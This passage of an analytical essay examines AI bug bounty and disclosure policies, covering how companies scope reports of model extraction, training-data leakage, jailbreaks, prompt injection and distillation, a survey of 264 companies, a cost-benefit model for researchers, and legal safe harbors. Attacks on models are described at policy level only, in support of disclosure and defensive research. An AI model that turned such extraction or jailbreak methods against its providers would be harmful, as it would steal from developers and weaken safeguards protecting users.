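Google's answer on the final layer is definite now, but it wasn't in 2023. Google (2023) accepted attacks that extracted "the exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model, but excluded attacks in which "the architecture and weights are not extracted precisely." Because the wording changes from "or" to "and", the result is unclear for an attack that recovers the whole architecture exactly but the weights only roughly. Such an attack qualifies under the first rule, but the second may exclude it if Google meant that an attack had to get both right.

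The attack by Carlini and colleagues finds the model's exact width, but width is only one part of the architecture. The attack also recovers a layer up to an unknown change of coordinates, and whether that recovery is exact depends on whether the change counts as a difference. Google changed its API after learning of the attack, so it evidently thought the flaw was worth fixing, whatever its bounty rules required.

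The 2025 wording requires complete parameters, and a single layer falls far short of that. The last layer of the smallest original Llama model has about 131 million parameters (a width of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000), or about 2% of the model's nearly 7 billion. In the largest original Llama model, which has 65 billion parameters, the last layer's share is about 0.4%.

Google replaced "exact" in its 2023 rules with "complete" in its 2025 rules. Companies often round a model's weights to save memory. A thief who copied the rounded version would have a complete set of parameters, but not the exact originals. The 2025 rules would cover that theft, while the 2023 rules, read strictly, might not.

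The new wording has its own gap, because Google hasn't said how much of a model an attack must recover. An attack that recovered every layer except one would be incomplete, although the thief could probably train a replacement for the missing layer at a small fraction of the model's original cost. Google would surely want to hear about such an attack, and a panel could still pay for it because the list of categories is open-ended. A researcher who recovered a smaller part of the model couldn't count on being paid.

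0DIN's wording could support either answer. It cites "Full ML Model Access" from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, which counts against the attack because one layer is far from full access. 0DIN also warns that a thief could clone the model's performance, which is what distillation does. But it describes this as a result of having the model's internal components, which someone who distills a model never has.

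### GitHub and Amazon

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, is stricter about one kind of memorized secret than any of the six programs. As of November 2026, its rules for Copilot, its coding assistant, exclude payment for "any strings suggested by Copilot that resemble tokens." Tokens are keys that give software access to an account. A coding model can memorize one if a programmer accidentally left it in code that later became training data.

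The exclusion applies even if the key works. GitHub doesn't explain why, but coding assistants can easily invent strings that look like keys, and someone would have to test each one. But GitHub issues its own access keys and could check those almost instantly, so it could accept working GitHub keys and exclude everything else with little extra work for its analysts.

GitHub's rules don't mention phone numbers or books. They exclude reading a model's name or version, so a researcher who found another small fact about a model, such as its width, would have reason to doubt that GitHub wanted it reported.

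The right place to report a memorized secret also depends on where it appeared. Microsoft maintains Copilot's inline suggestions in the code editor Visual Studio Code, and GitHub sends reports about them to Microsoft. If an OpenAI model produced the suggestion, OpenAI may be the only company able to retrain that model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on other developers' models either forward such reports or disclose which models they use.

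Amazon's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, describes some problems with a model's output as possibly "about responsible AI usage" and as having "no clear application security impact." Under that policy, a researcher would find it hard to get paid for showing that a model can recite a book. Extracting a private phone number is more likely to qualify, because the researcher can point to a breach of confidentiality. Piao and colleagues also list Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that give model theft significant attention.

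### How 264 companies draw these lines

Piao, Li and Woods studied 264 companies, including GitHub and Amazon. To find companies that build AI products, they used lists from the research firm Gartner in nine categories, including chatbots, coding assistants and data science platforms. They merged the entries so that each company appeared once. They then searched for each company's disclosure policy in its website's security contact file, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and checked the results against the company's own site.

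The 96 companies with no reporting channel are the 36% mentioned at the start, and the 48 whose policies mention AI flaws are 18% of the sample. About 8% of model developers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

The team divided the AI passages in the 48 policies into 422 units, each containing one idea. Two of the authors labeled the same random sample of 100 units separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The first author then labeled the rest. The policies contained 140 mentions of particular AI flaws, and the team recorded whether each mention put the flaw in or out of scope. These are the counts closest to the findings in the table above:

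| Flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report that model extraction is in scope 90% of the time, but this refers to nine of ten mentions, not 90% of companies. Even if each of the nine came from a different company, those companies would make up about 3% of the sample, and one of them changing its policy would lower the figure to 80%. The percentages for inference attacks and data leakage are based on even fewer mentions.

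A count of mentions also leaves out their conditions. Google's 2023 criteria and Microsoft's rules both cover model extraction in some form, but the two companies could disagree about whether extracting only the final layer qualifies. So the nine mentions don't show that nine companies would accept the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

A program's declared scope also doesn't show what the company has paid for. A company can list a flaw for years without paying for a report of it, and none of the six programs has disclosed a payment for model stealing through queries. Companies can also pay for flaws that their policies don't mention. Piao and colleagues count 115 companies as silent, meaning they have a reporting channel but haven't updated their policies for AI. Of these, 49 use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms let researchers choose an AI flaw from a menu and submit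 a report without learning whether the company wants it. Another ten companies in the sample run private programs whose scope outsiders can't see.

Some of the study's totals are slightly inconsistent. The team counts 46 companies that clarify how to report AI flaws and seven that refuse all such reports, for a total of 53, but only 48 policies mention AI flaws. The groups are therefore best treated as approximate.

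The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before Google opened its current program, OpenAI launched its safety bounty or Anthropic opened its bounty to the public. The first AI-related change that the team found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. At least 20 companies made such changes in 2024 alone. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

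The six programs' policies are also far from typical. Piao and colleagues put only nine companies in their most supportive group, whose members have detailed AI rules and encourage reports. The nine include Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mozilla. The many unclear cells in the first table therefore come from some of the most detailed policies available. A researcher who finds a memorized phone number in a smaller company's chatbot will usually have less guidance.

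### Why companies draw the lines there

Piao and colleagues sorted the 140 mentions into three groups. Policies accepted 29 of the 32 flaws they described by the security goal at stake, such as keeping customers out of each other's data. They accepted 40 of the 58 attacks on the model itself, including model extraction and jailbreaks, and 25 of the 50 problems with what a product generates, such as false or harmful answers. These counts and the six programs' rules suggest that companies prefer flaws that have a discrete fix, harm an identifiable victim, or threaten the companies' own secrets.

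OpenAI defends the preference for discrete flaws by saying that model safety issues can't be fixed directly. Google has made a similar point about jailbreaks, writing that fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible." A company that paid for every instance of a weakness it couldn't fix might keep paying for the same weakness indefinitely. Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that helps the companies' case, which is that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar in an abusive message.

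This defense is weak because a flaw can do just as much harm when it is hard to fix. A company that rejects reports because it can't repair its model still sells it, and other people bear the risk. The company could limit the cost by paying only for the first example of each new method. It could also pay for failures in the controls around the model, such as an output filter, which engineers can fix without retraining the model.

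Only two companies in the study gave being hard to fix as a reason for excluding AI flaws. Eight wrote that the reports didn't demonstrate enough impact, and seven wrote that the model was behaving as expected. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models."

Impact usually means harm to someone other than the user. One of Google's objections to jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. GitHub likewise pays for prompt injection only if it has a concrete result, such as exposing another customer's data or triggering an action that should have required the user's confirmation.

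But a rule designed to protect one account from another can fail to cover someone who has no account, and the phone number's owner may not have one. Meta and Microsoft avoid this problem by naming training data in their rules, and the other companies could do the same by adding a sentence to theirs.

Copyrighted books are an exception to the preference for identifiable victims. A book's author is easy to identify, yet no program clearly pays for reports of a model reciting a book. Bounty analysts are in no position to judge fair use, as companies can point out, but they can confirm that a filter failed without settling the legal question. A company fighting a copyright lawsuit may also prefer not to buy reports that could become evidence against it, although no company gives this as a reason.

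The preference for protecting company secrets is clearest in model extraction, which is mentioned as in scope nine times and out of scope once. This preference also explains why OpenAI pays for reports of leaked reasoning, which mostly threatens OpenAI, but has no category for a leaked phone number. Companies can reasonably argue that they know what their models are worth and can check a claim about stolen weights against the originals. Model theft can also endanger the public, because someone with a full copy of a model can remove its safeguards.

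The main objection is that the people most often harmed by AI products get less attention. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies put such problems in scope. Privacy breaches made up 11%. Model theft and inputs designed to fool a model each accounted for less than 10%, although several large companies cover them at length in their policies.

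This comparison is weaker than it looks. The database depends heavily on press reports, and a chatbot that insults someone is easier to report on than a model theft, which the owner may not notice. Bounties also aren't the only way to deal with bias or misinformation. Piao and colleagues argue that companies should at least collect reports of these problems and track the trends, but not that they should pay for them.

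Rewards aren't always higher for findings that expose company secrets, either. By McDade's figures, Google's maximum base reward for model theft is a third of its maximum for exfiltrating sensitive data.

### Distillation as a matter for contracts and governments

Companies regard distillation as theft, but none of the six programs clearly pays for reports of it. The companies object to what customers do with a model's answers, not to a flaw in the product. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using those answers to build competing models, and Google also treats distillation as a breach of its terms.

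Contracts offer limited protection against distillation. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A developer's terms of service bind the customer who accepted them, but an imitator may buy the model's answers through somebody else. Suing a company in another country can also be slow, and a judgment can be hard to enforce.

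*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

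If the official is right, distillation has mattered far more in practice than anything else in the first table. A bounty might not help, though, because the best evidence is in the companies' own records of who sent which queries, and outside researchers can't see those. A researcher could test whether a company notices distillation by collecting answers in bulk and training an imitation on them. But she would probably be breaking the company's terms, and a safe harbor might not protect her, because safe harbors generally cover research into vulnerabilities and companies don't clearly count distillation as one.

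A researcher can more safely report a flaw that makes distillation cheaper, but the reward depends on the company. If a bug lets one account collect far more answers than its owner has paid for, OpenAI's safety program could pay up to $7,500, provided the bug gets around the company's controls on automated use. GitHub treats extra Copilot usage as a billing matter and pays nothing unless the bug also crosses a security boundary, for instance by using up another organization's allowance.

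## How scope affects the choice to report or publish

A researcher who has read a program's rules can report her finding and stay silent, report it and then publish, publish without telling the company, or decide not to do the research. Scope affects this choice because companies rarely pay for findings outside it, and because the safe harbor for testing usually protects only research that follows the policy. Scope also affects how long she has to keep quiet and how likely the company is to fix the flaw.

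A researcher who emails Anthropic about an out-of-scope jailbreak can't expect a bounty, but she probably doesn't need written confirmation before she publishes either. A narrow scope could therefore push researchers toward publishing or away from the research altogether, depending on what they hope to get out of it.

### Adding up the gains and losses

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. A simple version for this decision is

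$$E = qB + kV + pF - rL - c$$

- $B$ is the bounty, and $q$ is the chance that the company pays it.
- $V$ is what publishing immediately would be worth to the researcher, mostly in reputation and career prospects. $k$ is the share of that value she gets: 0 if she never publishes, 1 if she publishes at once, and something in between if she waits.
- $F$ is what a fix is worth to her because she cares about the people at risk, and $p$ is the chance that the company makes one.
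- $L$ is what she loses if the company closes her accounts or takes legal action, and $r$ is the chance that it does.
- $c$ is the cost of the research, plus the cost of reporting if she reports.

Not doing the research is worth zero.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the bounty is $5,000, a reprisal would cost the researcher $20,000, the research costs $1,500 and a report costs another $500. An academic values a publication at $12,000 and a fix at $2,000. A freelance bounty hunter values them at $1,000 and $500. The probabilities are the same for both of them:

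| Choice | $q$ | $k$ | $p$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope: report, stay silent | 60% | 0 | 70% | 1% |
| In scope: report, then publish | 60% | 0.8 | 80% | 1% |
| Out of scope: report, stay silent | 0% | 0 | 20% | 5% |
| Out of scope: report, then publish | 0% | 0.9 | 50% | 5% |
| Either: publish without notice | 0% | 1 | 50% | 15% |

The numbers for publishing without notice are the same whether or not the finding is in scope, because publishing this way forfeits the bounty and the safe harbor even for an in-scope finding. A researcher who reports an out-of-scope finding before publishing keeps more of the value of publishing (0.9 instead of 0.8) because she can set her own 90-day deadline instead of waiting for permission.

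If the finding is in scope and the academic reports it and then publishes, she can expect 0.6 × $5,000 + 0.8 × $12,000 + 0.8 × $2,000 − 0.01 × $20,000 − $2,000, which comes to $12,000. The other results follow in the same way:

| Choice | Academic, in scope | Academic, out of scope | Freelancer, in scope | Freelancer, out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, stay silent | $2,200 | −$2,600 | $1,150 | −$2,900 |
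| Report, then publish | **$12,000** | **$8,800** | **$2,000** | −$1,850 |
| Publish without notice | $8,500 | $8,500 | −$3,250 | −$3,250 |
| Don't do the research | $0 | $0 | $0 | **$0** |

The freelancer does best to report the finding and then publish if it's in scope, but to skip the research if it's out of scope. Losing the bounty is enough to change her choice, because it lowers her expected return by $3,000, from a $2,000 gain to a $1,000 loss. Unclear rules can have the same effect. If the other in-scope numbers stay the same, she needs at least a 20% chance of payment to break even, and her chance may be lower than that if an analyst could read the category as either in or out of scope.

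The academic reports and publishes whether or not the finding is in scope, but reporting beats publishing without notice by $3,500 when it is in scope and by only $300 when it isn't. With an out-of-scope finding, she would do better to publish at once if waiting reduced the value of publishing by 13% instead of 10%. For an academic who never applies for bounties, the change in scope would lower the expected gain only from $9,000 to $8,800.

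Confidentiality terms can make the academic worse off when a finding is in scope. Suppose the program never gives permission to publish. The freelancer would stay silent and come out $1,150 ahead. The academic would get $2,200 for staying silent but $8,500 for publishing without notice, so she would bypass the program. If the same finding were out of scope, she would report it before publishing.

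The comparison changes if the researcher comes across the flaw by accident, like the one who found the stranger's address. She has already done the research, so she only has to decide whether to tell anyone. With these numbers, a freelancer who reports an out-of-scope finding and then publishes it still loses $350, mostly because of the risk of reprisal. Unless 0DIN will buy the finding, she does best to tell nobody, and the company never learns that its model gives out the address.

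The formula treats a 5% chance of losing $20,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000. Someone without a lawyer or a university behind her might fear the 5% chance far more, and the formula would then understate how much legal risk matters.

### Terms of service

Most of that risk comes from the terms a customer accepts when opening an account. Terms that forbid reverse engineering could apply to calculating a model's weights from its answers, and a ban on automated collection of outputs could apply to any large extraction experiment. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and concluded that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that finds flaws in models, including jailbreaking. The companies have since revised many of their rules, so the details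 may have changed.

A company can enforce its terms by closing a researcher's account, without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem," and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

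A suspended researcher can lose more than the project that led to the suspension, because she may need the same account for all her other work on the model. She may also worry about her career. In his talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned the fear of losing a chance to work at the companies being tested. That fear would affect academics in AI security most, since some of them go on to work for the developers whose models they attacked.

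Some terms address copyright disputes, so they matter to anyone extracting books. Midjourney warned customers that if their knowing infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's right to the model if the user filed an intellectual property lawsuit involving its outputs. A researcher who only publishes a paper isn't suing anyone, but the risk that a company will read such a clause broadly may still deter her.

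### Computer-fraud and copyright law

Two US laws could turn a dispute over terms into a lawsuit. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. A researcher querying ChatGPT through her own paid account is plainly allowed to use it, so the argument would be over whether an attack exceeds that permission. Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis of attacks on AI models complicated.

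The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company might argue that its output filter is such a measure, and that a prompt which gets a book past the filter circumvents it. Willful violations can be criminal if they are committed for private financial gain. That motive would be easier to allege against a freelancer seeking bounties than against an academic who typed the same prompt.

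Lawsuits against AI researchers are a remote risk, but companies may still call extraction an attack. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was the defendant in that case, and the newspaper was preparing a lawsuit rather than seeking a bounty. But the newspaper was trying to show that the model could reproduce its articles, and a researcher studying memorization would try to show the same kind of thing.

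The US Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in 2022 by announcing that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as work done solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability." A company that classifies memorized data as model content is in effect denying that it is a flaw or vulnerability, which leaves the researcher less sure that the policy covers her. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research," according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue.

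Researchers have also asked for a copyright exemption. Every three years the US Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions to section 1201, and one already covers security research. In its *Ex Parte Letter* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council told the office that researchers studying the trustworthiness of AI lacked comparable protection, and that the uncertainty was likely to discourage them. The proposed exemption would have covered research on harmful or undesirable outputs, including those that infringe copyright.

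IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the office rejected the proposal in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. In other words, an exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing researchers' accounts.

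The refusal helped researchers in one respect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reads the final rule as confirming that the usual techniques of AI trustworthiness research don't violate section 1201. If that reading is right, a researcher has less to fear from copyright law than from her contract with the company. But the Center had campaigned for the clarification, and a court might see a particular attack differently.

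The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the new exemption requests into ten classes, with first comments due on December 7, 2026. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030.

### What a safe harbor covers when the finding is out of scope

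A safe harbor deals with the contract and both laws at once. GitHub, for example, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over good-faith research under its bounty policy, and exempts that research from some of its site rules. It can't make this promise for other companies. If a finding in its Copilot assistant also affects another company, GitHub will share non-identifying details only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher. It won't share her name without her written permission.

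A finding can be out of scope because of the product or because of the type of flaw. Testing a product outside the program is risky because the company never gave permission. If only the flaw is out of scope, the company may be refusing to pay for it or refusing to authorize research on it, and the policy's wording may be the only way to tell which. Anthropic lists clickjacking on unimportant pages among the flaws "excluded from rewards," which suggests that it would tolerate research on them. But it puts jailbreaks and other content issues out of scope "for this program," and because the program includes the safe harbor, research on those issues may not be protected.

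Even a researcher whose finding is in scope depends on the company's judgment of her conduct. Longpre and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Anthropic's May 2026 rules still reserve that right. HackerOne lists the old disclosure program, which closed that month (Anthropic, 2026), as covered by the platform's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard promise for ordinary security research. That field is blank in the record of the new bounty, published the same day. Anthropic's own safe harbor text barely changed, so the blank may only mean that nobody had filled in the new program's settings yet.

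In response to an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI expanded its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." The word "academic" could exclude freelance researchers, who have more to lose because they are less likely to have a university's lawyers to help them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

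### Proposals for a broader promise

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company wouldn't sue over good-faith research, would treat it as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and would waive any conflicting terms of service. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize researchers' accounts and, after a transparent appeal, would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. Both would cover every kind of output that the company's usage policy forbids, so a finding could be protected without qualifying for a bounty.

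Under the proposal, criminals would gain little by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on how people had behaved, judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law, violated people's privacy or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection. Companies could also let universities or nonprofit organizations vet researchers in advance. The University of Michigan already does something similar for access to Meta's social media data.

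The proposed rules would suit some attacks better than others. They would limit confidentiality to an agreed period, usually 90 days, which would help researchers who now face an open-ended wait. But researchers who came across other people's confidential data would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies. A researcher who extracted a private phone number couldn't rerun the prompt 300 times to measure how often the number appears, which many analysts would want to know. An exception for repeating the same prompt would solve this without exposing anyone else.

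*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the argument to the reporting process. It called for standard report forms, broader disclosure programs with legal protection, and a way to send a report to every affected company. The last proposal would help with flaws shared by several models, which researchers now have to report to each developer separately.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against researchers for it, grant them limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support them if someone else brings a claim. The promise applies only to systems that the company owns or controls.

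HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide for companies says that adopting the safe harbor text doesn't change a program's scope. A company could therefore protect a researcher who extracts training data and still pay her nothing. In the invented example, a promise that cut the risk of reprisal from 5% to 1% would be worth $800 to each researcher. The academic's advantage from reporting first would rise from $300 to $1,100, but the freelancer would still lose $1,050 and would not take part.

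The guide also rejects the sole-discretion rule, under which a company alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and it doesn't let companies withdraw the protection retroactively. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, but each company has to opt in to the AI version. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne's staff can turn the AI version off.

No major AI developer is known to have adopted HackerOne's safe harbor. The launch announcement lists Anthropic among the organizations that use HackerOne, but using the platform doesn't mean a company has adopted the safe harbor, and the AI field in the record of Anthropic's bounty was blank in May 2026. OpenAI handles its reports through Bugcrowd, and Google, Microsoft and Meta have their own portals, so a standard offered to HackerOne's customers doesn't directly apply to them, though they could copy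 its wording. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on the launch.

### Evidence that the rules change what researchers do

The invented numbers illustrate how scope could matter, but they don't measure its actual effect. The best evidence that payment matters comes from ordinary software. Piao and colleagues cite research showing that bug bounty programs increase the number of flaws people report, often for less than a company would spend on finding them itself. AI researchers probably respond to money at least somewhat too. But those studies cover programs that mostly buy familiar kinds of flaw, so they don't show how many more reports of memorized data a company would get by paying for them.

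In surveys that Piao and colleagues cite, bounty hunters also complain about slow replies, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback. Some find the rules ambiguous, which clearer scope would help with. The other complaints are about what happens after someone submits a report, so a company could add training-data extraction to its scope without resolving them.

AI researchers have had similar experiences, and being in scope evidently doesn't guarantee a useful reply. Boucher and colleagues found that hidden characters in a text could fool several commercial language systems. They got little response when they reported the problem, and most of the companies hadn't fixed it when the researchers published. Green's 2026 report about hidden reasoning got no acknowledgment that it concerned security, although OpenAI had begun paying for such leaks two months earlier.

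The evidence about permission comes mainly from Longpre and colleagues' informal discussions with other researchers. Some waited to see whether a company punished the first person to try something. Others chose milder attacks than the ones they thought most important, or shared results only with close contacts because they didn't know whether they could publish. Several believed that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its research programs.

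They also noticed that much of the research concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers could run Llama 2 on their own computers, without an account that could be suspended. This fits the idea that permission affects what people study, but Llama 2 was also free and researchers could examine far more of its inner workings, so fear of suspension may explain only part of its popularity.

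These accounts are probably biased, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from people who went ahead with the research and exclude anyone the rules deterred completely. This probably makes the deterrent look weaker than it is, although people who want a safe harbor also have a reason to emphasize the obstacles.

None of this isolates the effect of scope. Piao and colleagues called for studies comparing how different policy designs affect reporting and repair, which they couldn't do themselves because they examined policies, not the reports companies received. A good study would compare what happened before and after a rule change, such as OpenAI's launch of its safety bounty in March 2026. The company's records could show whether it then received more good reports of the newly eligible kinds, or only more reports.

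Researchers outside OpenAI would need access to those records, and even then they would have trouble separating the effect of the new rules from that of other changes in 2026, including better AI tools for finding flaws. They would also want to count papers published without notifying the company. Abandoned research would be the hardest to count, because it leaves almost no trace.

### Would a wider scope help?

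The simplest argument against widening scope is that researchers already report these flaws without being paid. The teams behind the three published attacks all notified the companies, and none mentions a bounty. Similarly, under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI follows other companies' reporting procedures when it finds flaws in their software but generally won't take part in bounty programs.

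This is good evidence that well-placed researchers don't need to be paid. It fits the example of the academic who ignores bounties and barely notices a change in scope. It isn't evidence about freelancers, because most of the researchers had salaries, and both they and OpenAI had reasons to report that were unrelated to the bounty. If only such people look for memorized data, companies will hear mainly about the flaws that make good papers. A leak that affects one language or one obscure product might never be published in a journal, but a freelancer could be willing to spend an afternoon on it for $1,000.

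Companies can also argue that publication gets flaws fixed whatever a program's scope, but a publication deadline can't be relied on to produce a fix when the problem is the memorized text itself. The method for extracting books still worked on some systems after the 90-day wait. Companies seem to have blocked or limited the other two published attacks before the papers came out, and the prospect of publication probably helped, but they had a specific setting to restrict and an odd prompt to block. Publication also works best for people whose papers get attention, and it warns attackers too.

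The most serious objection is the volume of reports. The curl software project announced in January 2026 that it would close its bounty because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written reports, and Google has paused part of its open-source program for similar reasons. The formula shows why. If an AI tool can write a plausible report for $2 and the bounty is $500, the sender breaks even when 1 report in 250 succeeds, and the company bears the cost of reading the other 249.

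Platforms have begun to punish bad reports. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a post by the makers of an AI tool that looks for software flaws, describes new HackerOne rules on misuse of AI. The first offense earns a final warning, the second a 12-month suspension and the third a permanent ban. The post describes the rules as already in force but is dated five days before them, so its account needs some caution. Penalties of this kind should deter bad reports. If a bad report carried an expected penalty equivalent to losing $50, the $2 report would need about a 9% chance of success to be worth sending.

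The penalties could also affect honest research on models. According to pwnkit, misuse includes out-of-scope reports and excessive traffic. A researcher who used an AI tool to run thousands of extraction queries and misjudged an unclear scope might be guilty of both, and could lose access to every program on the platform.

Rules against automation make this worse. pwnkit examined the 590 HackerOne programs visible to one researcher's account, run by all kinds of organizations, and found that 131 prohibited automated testing, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 didn't mention it, and only two explicitly allowed it. The programs were sorted by keyword search, so some are probably in the wrong group. The figures still suggest that a researcher who needs a script to show how often a model recites a phone number can rarely be sure she is allowed to run one.

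Whether a wider scope would add to the flood of false reports depends on how easily the company can check the new ones. A claim about a model's width is easy to check because it is a single number and the company knows the correct value. A fake report about memorized data is much easier to produce, since any chatbot can invent a convincing name and address, and someone then has to search the training data to disprove it. A company that paid for every such report would probably receive thousands of fake ones.

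A company could accept reports of extracted training data without inviting false ones. Anthropic already closes AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. A company could also require the repeated trials and comparison text that a careful report would include, and have a program rerun the prompt before a person reads the report. A model would rarely invent the same address in repeated fresh conversations, but it can happen, so the company would still have to search its training data to check the few reports that passed.

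These checks would also take honest researchers more time, and the freelancer in the example, whose expected gain is only $2,000, might not report if they took too long. A company could add the legal protection first, since promising not to sue over out-of-scope research costs the company little and gives nobody a reason to submit worthless reports. That would mostly help people who already intend to publish, and the company would still have to pay freelancers to get reports from them.
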